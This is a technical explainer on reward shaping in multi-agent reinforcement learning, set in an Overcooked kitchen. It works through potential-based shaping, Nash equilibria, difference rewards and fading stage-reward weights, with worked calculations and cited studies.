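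Overcooked episodes normally stop at step 400, even if soups are unfinished or undelivered. Suppose the potential counts a plated soup as 17, whether a cook holds it or it stands on a counter, and each onion in a second pot as 3. Shortly before the end, a cook with a plated soup has time either to deliver it or to put it down and add two onions to the other pot. Ignoring discounting over so few steps, delivery earns 20 − 17 = 3 points and adding the onions earns 6. A cook that can see how much time is left would learn to leave the soup on the counter and start another that won't be delivered. If the final potential is set to zero, a cook that does this loses 23 points on the last step, 17 for the soup and 6 for the onions, so delivery is again 20 points better.

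The effect is small when discounted back to the start of the episode. At a γ of 0.99, a reward 400 steps away keeps only 1.8% of its value, so 17 points at that distance are worth about 0.3. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this kind of estimate to bound the effect in their own episodes, which stop after 324 steps. They don't reset the potential to zero when time runs out, and they calculate that what remains can shift the return by at most about 4% of the largest potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, are stricter and hold that the potential must be zero when time runs out as well.

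Which view is right depends on how the learning algorithm handles the time limit. Some implementations treat it as an interruption and add the critic's estimate of the reward the agent would have received afterwards. If accurate, this estimate already includes the deduction that offsets the earlier shaping rewards. If the implementation counts the return after step 400 as zero, the designer has to apply that deduction explicitly.

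### Why the guarantee does not promise speed

Ng, Harada and Russell tested their method on a square grid in which the agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Every step costs 1 point, there is no discounting, and an attempted move succeeds with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An attempt to move towards the goal therefore gains about 0.8 squares on average. This gave them an estimate of the value of each state, which they used as the potential:

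Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal, counted in squares along the grid) / 0.8

With this potential, a successful step towards the goal earns 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 points and a step away loses 2.25. The agent gets useful information on nearly every move, whereas the original reward is −1 whatever it does. A potential half as large was also tried.

A second grid is closer to the soup kitchen. The agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. The potential there was

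Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5,

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If t is 20, the potential rises from −18 at the start to −2 after the fourth flag, and each flag is worth 4 points. They compared this with a more finely tuned estimate. Ng, Harada and Russell report that such potentials can reduce learning time substantially.

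Both potentials approximate V*, the return that the best policy would earn from each state. Designers don't have V* in advance, because finding it amounts to solving the task. If a potential did equal V*, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task would be zero, and the agent would only have to look one step ahead.

How shaping helps became clearer when Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that use Q-learning. This method keeps a table with an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. One learner receives potential-based shaping and starts with some initial table. The other receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to each entry for state s. If both go through the same experiences, the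 error that drives the update is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

for the learner with shaping, and

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

for the one without. The two expressions are equal. The tables therefore change by the same amounts, and they always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state.

The learners also behave identically if they choose actions based on the differences between Q-values. They can do this by always taking the best action, by taking it except for a fixed share of random choices, or by using the common "softmax" rule, which picks each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its value. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and other methods that learn from successive predictions, including versions with eligibility traces, which spread each update over recently visited states. Bahrpeyma cautions against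 assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks or arbitrary learning rules.

For a learner that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping is a way of choosing the initial values, and a bad choice can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, the time needed to find a goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In tasks without randomness, optimistic initial values keep that time polynomial. The best policy is the same in either case, but an agent may not find it in a reasonable amount of time.

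Even a perfect potential can fail in this way. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function, V*, as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When they set all initial Q-values to 1 or to −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With initial Q-values of 0, it converged quickly but took much longer to become stable. An agent whose Q-values start at 1 has to try every action before it can tell which is best, and one whose Q-values start at −1 may settle on whichever poor action it tries early. They suggest adding a constant to the potential of all non-final states, which changes the ordinary step rewards by a fixed amount and does not change the best policy. However, the whole correction falls on the final transition, which may make the agent seek or avoid the end of the episode.

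Müller and Kudenko also point out that small improvements can receive negative shaping rewards. Suppose the kitchen's designer adds 0.1 to the potential for each step that a cook with a plated soup takes towards the serving area. The first such step raises the potential from 17 to 17.1 and earns 0.99 × 17.1 − 17 = −0.07. A step in the wrong direction earns −0.27, so the better move still gets the higher reward, but a cook that is still learning is penalised for making it.

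PPO's critic plays a role similar to that of a table of Q-values. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic's prediction with shaping is its original prediction minus Φ, the prediction errors are the same as they would be without shaping. At first the critic predicts zero everywhere, so picking up a dish turns out 2.97 points better than predicted, and PPO makes it more likely. Once the critic has learned to predict −Φ, its prediction accounts for the later deduction, and picking up a dish is no better than predicted. The potential-based stage rewards then no longer push the policy in any direction, whether or not the cooks have ever delivered a soup. A flat reward continues to push the policy because a cook that earns it ends up with more points.

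Khabibullaev and Dandekar used 160 PPO runs to test how much the choice of potential matters. The agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the single gap in a wall or a line of lava, and saw only the five-by-five or seven-by-seven area around it. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both meet the theorem's conditions. With lava, agents learned clearly faster with the shortest-path potential than with the sparse reward alone, but the straight-line potential made no measurable difference. A third kind of reward gave a bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, and none of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task.

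The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. The potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and it had to be 0 in lava too because lava ends the episode. Halfway along, stepping into lava therefore gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. This makes no difference over a whole episode, because an agent that reaches the goal collects the same total shaping reward as one that steps into lava, but an agent early in training responds to the reward it has just received.

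Some agents with the shortest-path potential and the smaller view got stuck in loops in front of the ordinary wall and never learned to cross. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives for standing still, up to 0.01 points a step at the starting distance. They shifted the potential so that standing still earned a negative reward, but agents still got stuck.

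## Do those guarantees hold when several agents learn at once?

Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem applies to the soup kitchen only if the two cooks are treated as one agent. In practice the cooks often learn separately, and each adjusts its policy while the other's is changing. They can settle on a pair of policies that neither can improve alone, even if they could do much better by changing together.

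### A good and a poor equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, the policies (π₁*, …, πₙ*) are an equilibrium if

Vᵢ(s, π₁*, …, πᵢ*, …, πₙ*) ≥ Vᵢ(s, π₁*, …, πᵢ, …, πₙ*)

for every agent i, every state s and every policy πᵢ that agent i could adopt instead. Vᵢ is agent i's expected return from state s.

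Suppose that a long counter runs down the middle of a kitchen, with the onions on one side and the pot on the other. The cooks can carry every onion around the counter, or cook A can put onions on the counter for cook B to pick up on the other side. Both cooks receive the team's points, which in this invented example are as follows:

| | B takes onions from the counter | B carries its own onions |
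|---|---|---|
| A puts onions on the counter | 240 | 80 |
| A carries its own onions | 100 | 160 |

If the cooks have no other policies that do better, passing onions across the counter is an equilibrium, because the team's score drops to 100 if only A changes policy and to 80 if only B does. Carrying them around earns 80 points less but is also an equilibrium, because a cook that starts passing onions to a partner who ignores them only fills the counter.

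Early habits can determine which equilibrium the cooks reach. If B takes onions from the counter in a fraction q of episodes, A averages 80 + 160q points by passing and 160 − 60q by carrying. Passing is better for A only if q is above 36%. By the same calculation, B gains from using the counter only if A passes onions in more than 27% of episodes. If both start below these thresholds, each cook scores more by carrying, so passing becomes even rarer.

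### Why shaping preserves the equilibria

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. A similar paper was under review at the time. In it, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give each agent its own potential function Φᵢ and its own shaping reward,

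Fᵢ(s, s′) = γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s),

with a potential of zero in every state that ends the task. They prove that every equilibrium of the shaped game is an equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa. The agents' own rewards can differ too, so the result also covers competitors.

The proof holds the other agents' policies fixed. If B's policy is fixed, B is part of A's environment. A then faces an ordinary single-agent task, and the shaping rewards cancel as before. Shaping changes A's return from state s by −Φ_A(s), whatever A does.

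If A's potential is 5 at the start of an episode, A's four totals in the table each fall by 5, to 235, 75, 95 and 155 (ignoring discounting of the task's own points). A still loses 140 points by being the only one to stop passing, and 80 by being the only one to start. The same reasoning applies to B, with a different potential. The equilibria stay the same because they are defined by these comparisons, which don't change. The partner's policy has to be fixed only for the comparison, and it can change during training without affecting the result.

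Lu and colleagues also prove a converse, which they note is missing from Devlin and Kudenko's paper. If the added rewards are not potential-based, there may be a game in which they change the equilibrium. Their example has three states and is essentially the single-agent counterexample with added players whose choices have no effect.

With separate potentials, a designer can reward each cook for its own work without giving the cooks conflicting goals. With flat individual rewards, a cook could gain 6 points by leaving a delivery to its partner and putting onions in the next pot. If those points come from the cook's own potential, the shaping deducts them when that next soup is delivered, so the cook has no lasting reason to leave the delivery to its partner.

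A potential depends only on the state, and the state of the kitchen normally includes how many onions are in the pot but not who put them there. To reward only the cook who did the work, the designer has to add who put in each onion to the state.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

The theorem doesn't predict which policies the agents will finally learn, and shaping can affect that result. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values holds for any number of learning agents. For a single agent that explores enough, poor initial values only slow learning down. In a team, they can change the final result, because one agent's early choices affect what its partner experiences and learns, which in turn affects the first agent.

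In the kitchen with the long counter, suppose A's potential rises by 3 when it puts an onion on the counter. A then earns 2.97 points immediately, even if B ignores the onion. If this leads A to pass onions in more than 27% of episodes, B does better by taking them, and the pair can move to the equilibrium worth 240. Both equilibria exist with either potential, but one that rises when A carries an onion to the pot might instead keep the pair at the equilibrium worth 160.

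Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this effect in a small game based on one by Boutilier. At the start, agent 1 chooses between a safe route, which earns 9 points, and a state where both agents must choose a or b. They earn 10 points if they choose the same letter and lose 10 if they don't. The agents learn separately by Q-learning with γ = 1.

The helpful potential was 5 at the start, 10 where the agents choose letters, 15 after a match and 0 elsewhere. The harmful potential was 15 after a mismatch instead of a match. Devlin and Kudenko also tested flat bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 points for entering the start, the choice and the mismatch. They ran each version 100 times, for 100,000 episodes.

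| Added reward | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|
| None | The agents match 72% of the time |
| Helpful potential | The agents match 100% of the time |
| Harmful potential | The agents take the safe route and never match |
| Flat bonus for a mismatch | The agents choose different letters |

The flat bonus changed the game by making a mismatch worth 30 − 10 = 20 points, compared with 10 for a match, so failing to coordinate became the best choice. The harmful potential also rewarded a mismatch, but only by 5 points, and those points were subtracted on the next move. It could not make mismatching an equilibrium, but it did make the agents less likely to reach the best equilibrium.

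Agents with the harmful potential settled on the safe route after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took about 29,000 to converge. A designer who compared only convergence speed would have preferred the harmful potential to no shaping.

The safe route is an equilibrium, but only because agent 2's choice can be unpredictable. If agent 2 always chose a, agent 1 would do better to give up the safe 9 points and choose a as well. Staying safe is better only if agent 2 makes its more common choice less than 95% of the time. An agent that still explores at random may be that unpredictable, so exploration can help keep the pair at the poorer outcome.

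Because this is a tiny game with tables of values, it can't show how often shaping leads PPO agents to a worse equilibrium in Overcooked. It does show that shaping can leave a team worse off even when the theorem's conditions are met. Shaping can also improve the outcome. Devlin and Kudenko cite earlier work by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which one shaped agent led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

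A designer can also use potentials to encourage agents to take particular roles. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tests schemes in keepaway soccer that encourage players to take specific roles or keep a minimum distance from teammates. In a kitchen where either cook could do either job, a role-based scheme could settle which cook fetches the onions.

### Paying for a cook's own contribution

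Potentials can reward useful stages, but someone has to decide which stages are useful. Difference rewards address agent credit more directly. An agent receives the team's reward minus what the team would have earned without it:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

If two cooks, A and B, earn 240 points together and B would have earned 100 alone, A's difference reward is 140. If A stands in the corner while B earns those 100 points, A receives nothing, whereas a common reward would have given it 100.

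Difference rewards work less well in some kitchens. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can deliver a soup alone, so each cook's difference reward equals the full team reward and doesn't distinguish between them. Before the first delivery, the team earns zero with or without either cook, so a difference reward doesn't help them discover how to make soup. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues note in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2014) that difference rewards work best when the original reward has a gradient throughout, meaning that small improvements in behaviour bring small increases in reward. The reward for delivering soup doesn't increase gradually in this way.

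The designer also has to know or estimate what would have happened without the agent. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021) calculate this from the reward function if it is known and otherwise train a network to estimate the reward.

Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potentials in two ways:

- **Counterfactual as Potential (CaP)** keeps the team's reward and uses G₋ᵢ, the team's performance without agent i, as that agent's potential. The designer doesn't have to invent a potential.
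- **Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP)** gives each agent its difference reward and adds shaping from a potential that the designer writes by hand.

They tested both on a simulated beach with 100 agents, five sections and an ideal capacity of seven agents per section. A section with x agents contributes x·e^(−x/7) to the team's reward. Spreading the agents evenly gives a total of about 5.7. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a total of about 10.3. Agents that each pursue their own reward would be unlikely to reach that arrangement.

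When the agents made a single move per episode, DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. But the potential assigned agents to sections in the same proportions as the best arrangement, so the designer had already supplied most of the solution. A different potential, which rewarded slightly overcrowded sections, made the final result worse, though it hurt DRiP less than the plain team reward. Even with this potential, DRiP did about as well as the team reward did with the most helpful potential tested.

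CaP also overtook the team reward with the hand-written potential when the agents made five moves per episode instead of one, because the latter did much worse than before. The potential was the same in both tasks, so its success in the shorter one did not reliably indicate how useful it would be in the longer one.

A second task used a much less informative potential. Four agents had to spread out over a grid to observe four points of interest, and the potential only encouraged them to move away from the centre. On the large 100 by 100 grid, where each action had a 5% chance of failing, DRiP performed 196% better than difference rewards alone. Compared with the beach result, this is better evidence that a potential can help without containing the solution.

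CaP preserves the equilibria of the team's reward. Its potential changes as the teammates' behaviour changes, but Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* extends the guarantee to changing potentials. DRiP preserves the equilibria of the agents' difference rewards, which are not always the same as the team's. For example, a cook might hold on to the only available dish. The team would do badly without that cook, so the cook's difference reward could go up even though it has done nothing to help. Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP if the guarantee is essential and DRiP if performance matters more.

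### Teams in which each agent has its own task

*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that move through rooms full of numbered tokens. Each agent has its own task, such as reaching token 6 and then token 8. Some doors open only while an agent stands on a matching button, so the agents often need each other's help. The team earns 1 point when all of its tasks are complete and nothing before then.

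A finite automaton represents each task as a small diagram of the stages that remain and the events that lead from one to the next. The automata update at every step and are part of what the agents observe. This also records who did what, because the state includes each agent's own progress. An agent's potential is 1 if it has finished its own task and 0 otherwise.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained teams of two and four agents with PPO, with and without this shaping, using five random seeds for each setting. Without shaping, none of the policies escaped suboptimal solutions. With shaping and a pretrained representation of the tasks, the agents completed all their tasks in about 82% of test episodes in a two-agent layout and 74% in a similar four-agent layout. The test tasks were of the same kinds as those in training.

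Yalcinkaya and colleagues conclude that shaping is crucial. Their experiment supports the claim that rewarding intermediate progress is crucial, but they did not compare the potential with a flat bonus for finishing a task, so the result doesn't show that the potential-based form was necessary. They also cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem as a guarantee that the shaping preserves optimality. The theorem ensures that the best team policy is still an equilibrium, but PPO may settle on a different equilibrium.

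The paper defines the potential of a finished task as 1 in every state, including the last state of the episode. If the designer applies this definition as written, an agent that has finished its own task keeps a small bonus when time runs out, even if the team has failed. An agent with little time left could then prefer finishing its own task to holding a door for its partner.

The trained agents did help each other, however. In one episode, an agent with no task of its own stood on a button so that its partner could take a shortcut. Its potential was 1 from the start, so the shaping reward was the same whatever it did, and only the team's reward gave it a reason to help. (All the agents use the same policy network, so it may also have benefited from what agents with tasks had learned.)

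*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gets the potential from an AI model that can interpret images. The model compares the camera views of two agents at a time and estimates which agent is contributing more to the team. A statistical method turns these estimates into a score for each agent, and the scores become shares that add up to 1. Each agent's share is its potential, which is set to zero at the end of the task.

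Because the shares add up to 1, an agent can gain potential when a teammate appears less useful. If the shares were given as flat rewards, an agent might benefit from making its teammates look bad. With potential-based shaping, it loses any such gain by the end, although the immediate reward could still influence it early in training.

### Partners trained with different stage rewards

All of this concerns agents that learn together, but agents may also have to work with partners trained elsewhere. This is called zero-shot coordination if they get no chance to practise together. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar tested this in Overcooked with partners that had the same sparse reward but different stage rewards.

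They trained agents with ten different shapings for 100 million steps. Each shaping is a set of six reward weights, three for events and three for being near useful objects. For each shaping, they trained a varied population of agents and one more agent that learned to work well with all of them. These ten additional agents then voted on every action, and the most common choice was used.

Powell and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the ten shapings. One drew the weights at random, and another spread them evenly over the possible range. The other two used results from 41 earlier examples. One of these trained a small network to predict which weights would earn the highest sparse reward, and the other prompted a language model for suggestions. The plain baseline was a single agent trained the same way with the standard shaping, and the ensembled baseline was ten such agents that voted.

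The unfamiliar partners had learned with a multi-agent version of PPO and randomly chosen weights. The average sparse rewards with these partners were:

| Kitchen | Best choice of ten shapings | Ensembled baseline | Plain baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 131.4 | 67.4 | 20.6 |
| Random0_Medium | 59.3 | 36.2 | 15.0 |
| Unident_S | 78.5 | 35.8 | 22.5 |

Spreading the weights evenly worked best in Random3, and the prediction network worked best in the other two kitchens.

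In Random3, voting alone more than tripled the plain baseline's score without any change to the stage rewards, so much of the plain agent's difficulty did not come from having seen only one shaping. The further rise from 67.4 to 131.4 is better evidence of the habits that stage rewards leave behind, because the two teams both vote and differ only in their weights. It suggests that agents trained with different weights make soup in different ways, and that experience with several of these ways helps with an unfamiliar partner.

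But some weights may also produce agents that cook better. The prediction network selected weights with a high predicted sparse reward, and its average weights for the three event rewards were all above 9 out of 10. Random weights improved on the ensembled baseline by only 27% in Random3. Separating the two explanations would also require testing the same agents with unfamiliar partners trained on the standard shaping. If the gain were just as large with those partners, it would have little to do with differences in shaping.

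The weights in this study multiply flat rewards, so the theorems about equilibria don't apply. A partner with a high weight for being near the pot may have learned to stay there even when that is bad for the team. Another partner may make soup efficiently but have learned to carry its own onions, while the agent it is paired with has learned to pass them across the counter. Both problems would lower the score, and the published averages don't distinguish between them.

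Removing the stage rewards would give the cook at the pot a reason to move. But a pair that has settled on carrying onions is already in an equilibrium of the sparse reward, so neither cook would gain by changing alone. Powell and colleagues did not compare faded weights with constant ones, so we can't tell from their results how many of these habits fading would remove.

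## Why do designers fade the stage rewards out?

A team needs stage rewards most before its first soup, when it has no other reward to learn from. Once it delivers soups regularly, the 20 points per delivery can guide further learning, and the stage rewards mainly add the risk of rewarding the wrong behaviour. Many designers therefore fade them. They start with the shaping weight α at 1 and lower it during training, usually to zero. At training step t, the agents receive

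r(t) = r_sparse + α(t) · r_stage.

When α reaches zero, the shaped return J_sparse + αJ_stage equals J_sparse for every policy. From then on, the agents train on the same reward the designer will judge them by, even if the designer chose the stage rewards badly. The Nash equilibria of the game are again those of the sparse reward. This holds for any number of agents and doesn't require a potential function.

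### The dish loop during a fade

In the kitchen that pays 3 points for any dish pickup, the dish loop is worth 147.8 at full weight. All of this comes from stage rewards, so at weight α the loop is worth 147.8α. Making a soup every 40 steps is worth 74.8 at full weight, of which 40.4 comes from deliveries and 34.4 from stage rewards. At weight α it is worth 40.4 + 34.4α. The two are equal when

147.8α = 40.4 + 34.4α, or α = 40.4 / 113.4 ≈ 0.36.

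If the weight on the stage rewards fades linearly from 1 to 0, it drops below this point after 64% of the fade. From then on, making soup is worth more than the loop.

| Share of the fade completed | α | One cook repeats the dish loop | Both cooks repeat it | The pair makes soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 147.8 | 295.5 | 74.8 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 110.8 | 221.6 | 66.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 73.9 | 147.8 | 57.6 |
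| 75% | 0.25 | 36.9 | 73.9 | 49.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40.4 |

(These values treat α as constant. If the fade lasts 10 million steps, α falls by only 0.00004 during a 400-step episode, so the error is negligible.)

The threshold depends on what the cooks could do instead and how quickly they make soup. If both cooks repeat the loop and share the points, making soup earns more only when α falls below about 0.15, 85% of the way through the fade. A pair that makes a soup every 31 steps earns more than a single looping cook once α is below 0.54, but a pair that needs 80 steps per soup does so only below 0.12.

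As the designer lowers α, the values in the table change smoothly, but the best policy switches from looping to making soup at one particular weight, however slow the fade is. A pair that already makes soup therefore has to change very little during a gradual fade, since its behaviour is good at every weight, while a pair that has learned the loop has to change a great deal.

### How much can a small remaining weight cost?

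A designer who knew the threshold could keep α fixed at 0.1. But the threshold differs in every kitchen, and calculating it requires knowing in advance how agents might exploit the stage rewards. A general bound doesn't require that knowledge.

Suppose that stage rewards are never negative and never exceed b points per step. The discounted total J_stage of any policy then lies between 0 and b/(1 − γ). Let π* be the best policy for the sparse reward and π_α the best policy when the stage rewards have weight α. Since π_α is best under shaping,

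J_sparse(π_α) + αJ_stage(π_α) ≥ J_sparse(π*) + αJ_stage(π*).

Rearranging gives

J_sparse(π*) − J_sparse(π_α) ≤ α[J_stage(π_α) − J_stage(π*)] ≤ αb / (1 − γ).

The left side is what the team loses on the real task by optimising the shaped reward. With a constant weight, this loss is at most αb/(1 − γ), which shrinks to zero as α does.

The bound is loose because it allows for a policy that collects the maximum stage reward on every step, which no policy can do. In a kitchen with one pot, that maximum is 8 points for the two cooks together, 5 for the soup and 3 for a dish, so with γ at 0.99 the bound is 800α. Soup-making is worth only 40.4 points in deliveries, so the bound rules out a total loss only when α is below about 0.05. If two dish loops earn the most stage reward actually available, J_stage(π_α) − J_stage(π*) is at most 295.5 − 34.4 = 261. The loss is then at most 261α, which reaches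 40.4 at a weight of 0.15, the same weight at which the double loop starts to earn more than soup-making.

Lowering α also never makes the best policy worse at the task. Suppose the best policy at a lower α delivered less soup than the best policy at a higher α. It would have to make up for this by earning more stage reward. But stage rewards count for more at the higher α, so it would beat the other policy there too, and the other policy could not have been the best.

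### A bonus tested with and without fading

*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) proves corresponding results for a different kind of bonus. The agent learns with PPO, mostly on Atari games, and stores its highest-scoring episodes. It receives a bonus for actions that are more common in the ten best stored episodes than in its recent play, and a penalty for actions that are less common. The bonus is not potential-based, and its weight falls linearly to zero over the whole run.

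Pham and colleagues show that if the bonus stays on at a fixed size, the policy that is best under shaping loses at most 2‖b‖/(1 − γ) on the true objective, where ‖b‖ is the largest size the bonus can have. The factor of 2 appears because the bonus can be negative as well as positive, so two policies' bonus totals can differ by up to twice ‖b‖/(1 − γ). After the fade, every policy's shaped return equals its true return. But they add that fading does not undo earlier updates or produce the agent that training without a bonus would have produced.

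They compared faded and constant bonuses in several settings:

| Setting | Faded bonus | Constant bonus | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Atari games, one seed | 156.6% | 154.9% | 152.6% |
| Ten Atari games, bonus from a learned model of good play, three seeds | 63.1% | 68.4% | 142.7% |
| Defending a computer network, three seeds | −15.26 | −15.66 | −15.31 |
| 120 small tasks with a misleading bonus | 0.99 | −0.80 | 0.995 |

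Higher figures are better throughout. The Atari figures are median scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The network figures are average returns over 100 steps, and the last row is a normalised measure of progress.

The single-seed Atari comparison shows almost nothing about fading. With the same faded bonus, three seeds gave medians of 109.1%, 156.6% and 174.1%, so a difference of 1.7 points between two runs could easily be chance. Pham and colleagues conclude that this test does not show that the fade is important. The two comparisons with three seeds gave opposite results. In the second row, the constant bonus did better with every seed, though both versions did far worse than no bonus.

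The mechanism is much clearer in the 120 small tasks. Pham and colleagues reversed the preferences behind the bonus, so it favoured the wrong actions, and made it four times its standard strength. With a constant bonus, the agents settled on poor behaviour. They recovered almost completely when the bonus faded over 40 updates, and reached 0.93 when it faded over 100. Taken together, the four rows suggest that fading matters a great deal when the bonus conflicts with the task and very little when the two mostly agree.

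This bonus also differs from a stage reward because it is proportional to the average size of the task reward in the current batch. It nearly vanishes if the agent is earning nothing, so it could not have taught a team to make its first soup. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a designer removes a reward that the team has depended on from the start.

### Why fade shaping that is already safe?

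Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged at any constant weight, so in theory it doesn't need to fade. *PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026), a learning system for chip design, fades it anyway. One of its tasks is to place capacitors on a grid to stabilise the chip's power supply. The simulator gives no reward until the last capacitor is in place. The potential is higher when the capacitors are close to the point where the simulator measures the supply, and lower when they crowd together.

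Yang fades the shaping term because one that is too strong can dominate the original reward and slow learning, even though the theorem guarantees that shaping does not change the optimum. The weight falls along a cosine curve to a small minimum above zero. Yang describes this as a curriculum, in which knowledge of physics guides the agent early on and the simulator's reward takes over later.

In the kitchen, shaping rewards that cancel over time might still interfere with learning if the potential is large. Suppose that holding a dish has a potential of 1,000. The critic then has to learn that the shaped value of holding a dish is lower by 1,000. If it gets this figure wrong by 3%, its prediction is off by 30 points, more than the 20 points for a delivery. PPO uses these predictions to decide which actions turned out well, so the error can hide the effect of delivering a soup. With a potential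 of 3, the same relative error is 0.09 points. Lowering the weight on the shaping rewards also shrinks these errors.

On a 25-by-25 grid, Yang's system scored −15.70 without shaping and −17.40 with faded shaping, where lower is better. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fading from the effect of the shaping itself.

Fading may also reduce a bias in this case. The shaping rewards cancel except at the two ends of the episode, and Yang argues that they therefore introduce no bias. But the final state is the finished layout, and its potential depends on where the agent put the capacitors. Unless the implementation sets that potential to zero, as Grześ's result on episodic tasks requires, the shaping favours some finished layouts over others. A weight that stops above zero would then leave a little of this bias.

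### The weight and the potential must change together

Fading a potential-based reward has a technical trap. The obvious method is to calculate the usual shaping reward and multiply it by the current weight w(k), where k counts the steps:

w(k) · [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

When the weight on the stage rewards is constant, the reward an agent gains on entering a state cancels out the reward it loses on leaving. If the weight falls in between, the loss is scaled by the lower weight and no longer cancels the gain.

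Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 theorem on changing potentials gives the remedy. The shaping reward has to use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters. If the potential at step k is w(k)Φ, this gives

γw(k+1)Φ(s′) − w(k)Φ(s).

The weight is now w(k+1) both when the agent enters s′ and when it leaves, so the stage rewards cancel exactly as before. According to Bahrpeyma, the task's own rewards and dynamics must stay the same, and each potential must be known when the agent makes its decision. In an endless task the potentials must also stay within fixed limits, and in an episodic one the usual condition on the final potential still applies. Matching the weights this way also preserves the Nash equilibria when several agents learn.

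Subtracting the paired form from the simple one shows what the mistake amounts to:

w(k)[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] − [γw(k+1)Φ(s′) − w(k)Φ(s)] = γ(w(k) − w(k+1))Φ(s′)

The simple method is equivalent to correct shaping plus a small flat reward for being in a state with a high potential while the weight is falling. In the kitchen, the highest potential is 17, for holding a plated soup. If the weight falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 10 million steps, it drops by 0.0000001 per step, and the extra reward is at most

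0.99 × 0.0000001 × 17 ≈ 0.0000017 points per step.

A cook that held a soup throughout would gain a discounted total of less than 0.0002 points, which is too little to affect in practice whether it delivers the soup.

If the designer cuts the weight from 1 to 0 in a single step instead, the extra reward is 0.99 × 17, or about 17 points at once. A cook holding a soup at that moment has already received the stage rewards for it, and they are never deducted. If it could foresee the cut, it would gain by delaying the delivery until afterwards and earning the full 20 points. The paired form removes this incentive by deducting the 17 points at the moment of the cut. Without the paired form, the slow fade also adds about 17 points in total, but it spreads them over 10 million steps, so little of the total falls within the period that matters to any one decision.

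A designer can also avoid the problem by changing the weight only between episodes. Each episode then uses ordinary potential-based shaping with a constant weight, and the shaping rewards cancel as long as the final potential is zero. The pairing makes no difference for the flat stage rewards common in Overcooked, because they lack the guarantee anyway.

Fading needs more care with learning methods that store old experience and reuse it much later, unlike PPO, which discards each batch after updating on it. Bahrpeyma warns that recalculating only the arrival half of a stored reward with a newer potential breaks the cancellation. Recalculating both halves with the current potential restores ordinary shaping for that moment, but the learner then faces a series of slightly different problems. Fading also needs care when the weight depends on how well the agents are doing, and not just on the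 number of steps. The guarantee then applies to an enlarged task whose state includes whatever determines the weight, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

### What fading leaves in place

A gradual fade gives the critic time to adjust its value estimates as the reward changes. In the soup kitchen with flat stage rewards, the value of regular soup-making falls from 74.8 to 40.4 over the fade, even though the cooks' behavior stays the same. If the fade lasts 10 million steps and the critic's estimates lag 100,000 steps behind, they are too high by 0.34 points, compared with 34.4 right after a sudden cut. After such a cut, actions that are still as good as before earn less than the critic predicted, and PPO may make them less likely until the critic has adjusted.

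Many versions of PPO subtract the average error in each batch, which removes the part that is the same in every state. Some error remains because the critic still predicts more stage reward in some states than in others. For example, it predicts an immediate 5 points for a cook about to put soup in a dish, but a cook that has just done so has to wait for the next soup. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem on changing potentials doesn't address this problem either. The theorem covers which policies are best, not how a neural network learns when its target keeps changing.

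Habits are harder to correct because a trained pair explores so little. Suppose a pair has learned the dish loop so thoroughly that each cook does something else on only one step in 100. The figure is invented, but trained policies often do become nearly deterministic. When α falls below the threshold, making soup becomes the best policy, but PPO can learn this only if the cooks sometimes make one. The chance that a cook departs from its routine on four given steps in a row is one in 100 million, and a soup takes far more than four steps. A beginner that chooses among its six actions at random is much more likely to try something new.

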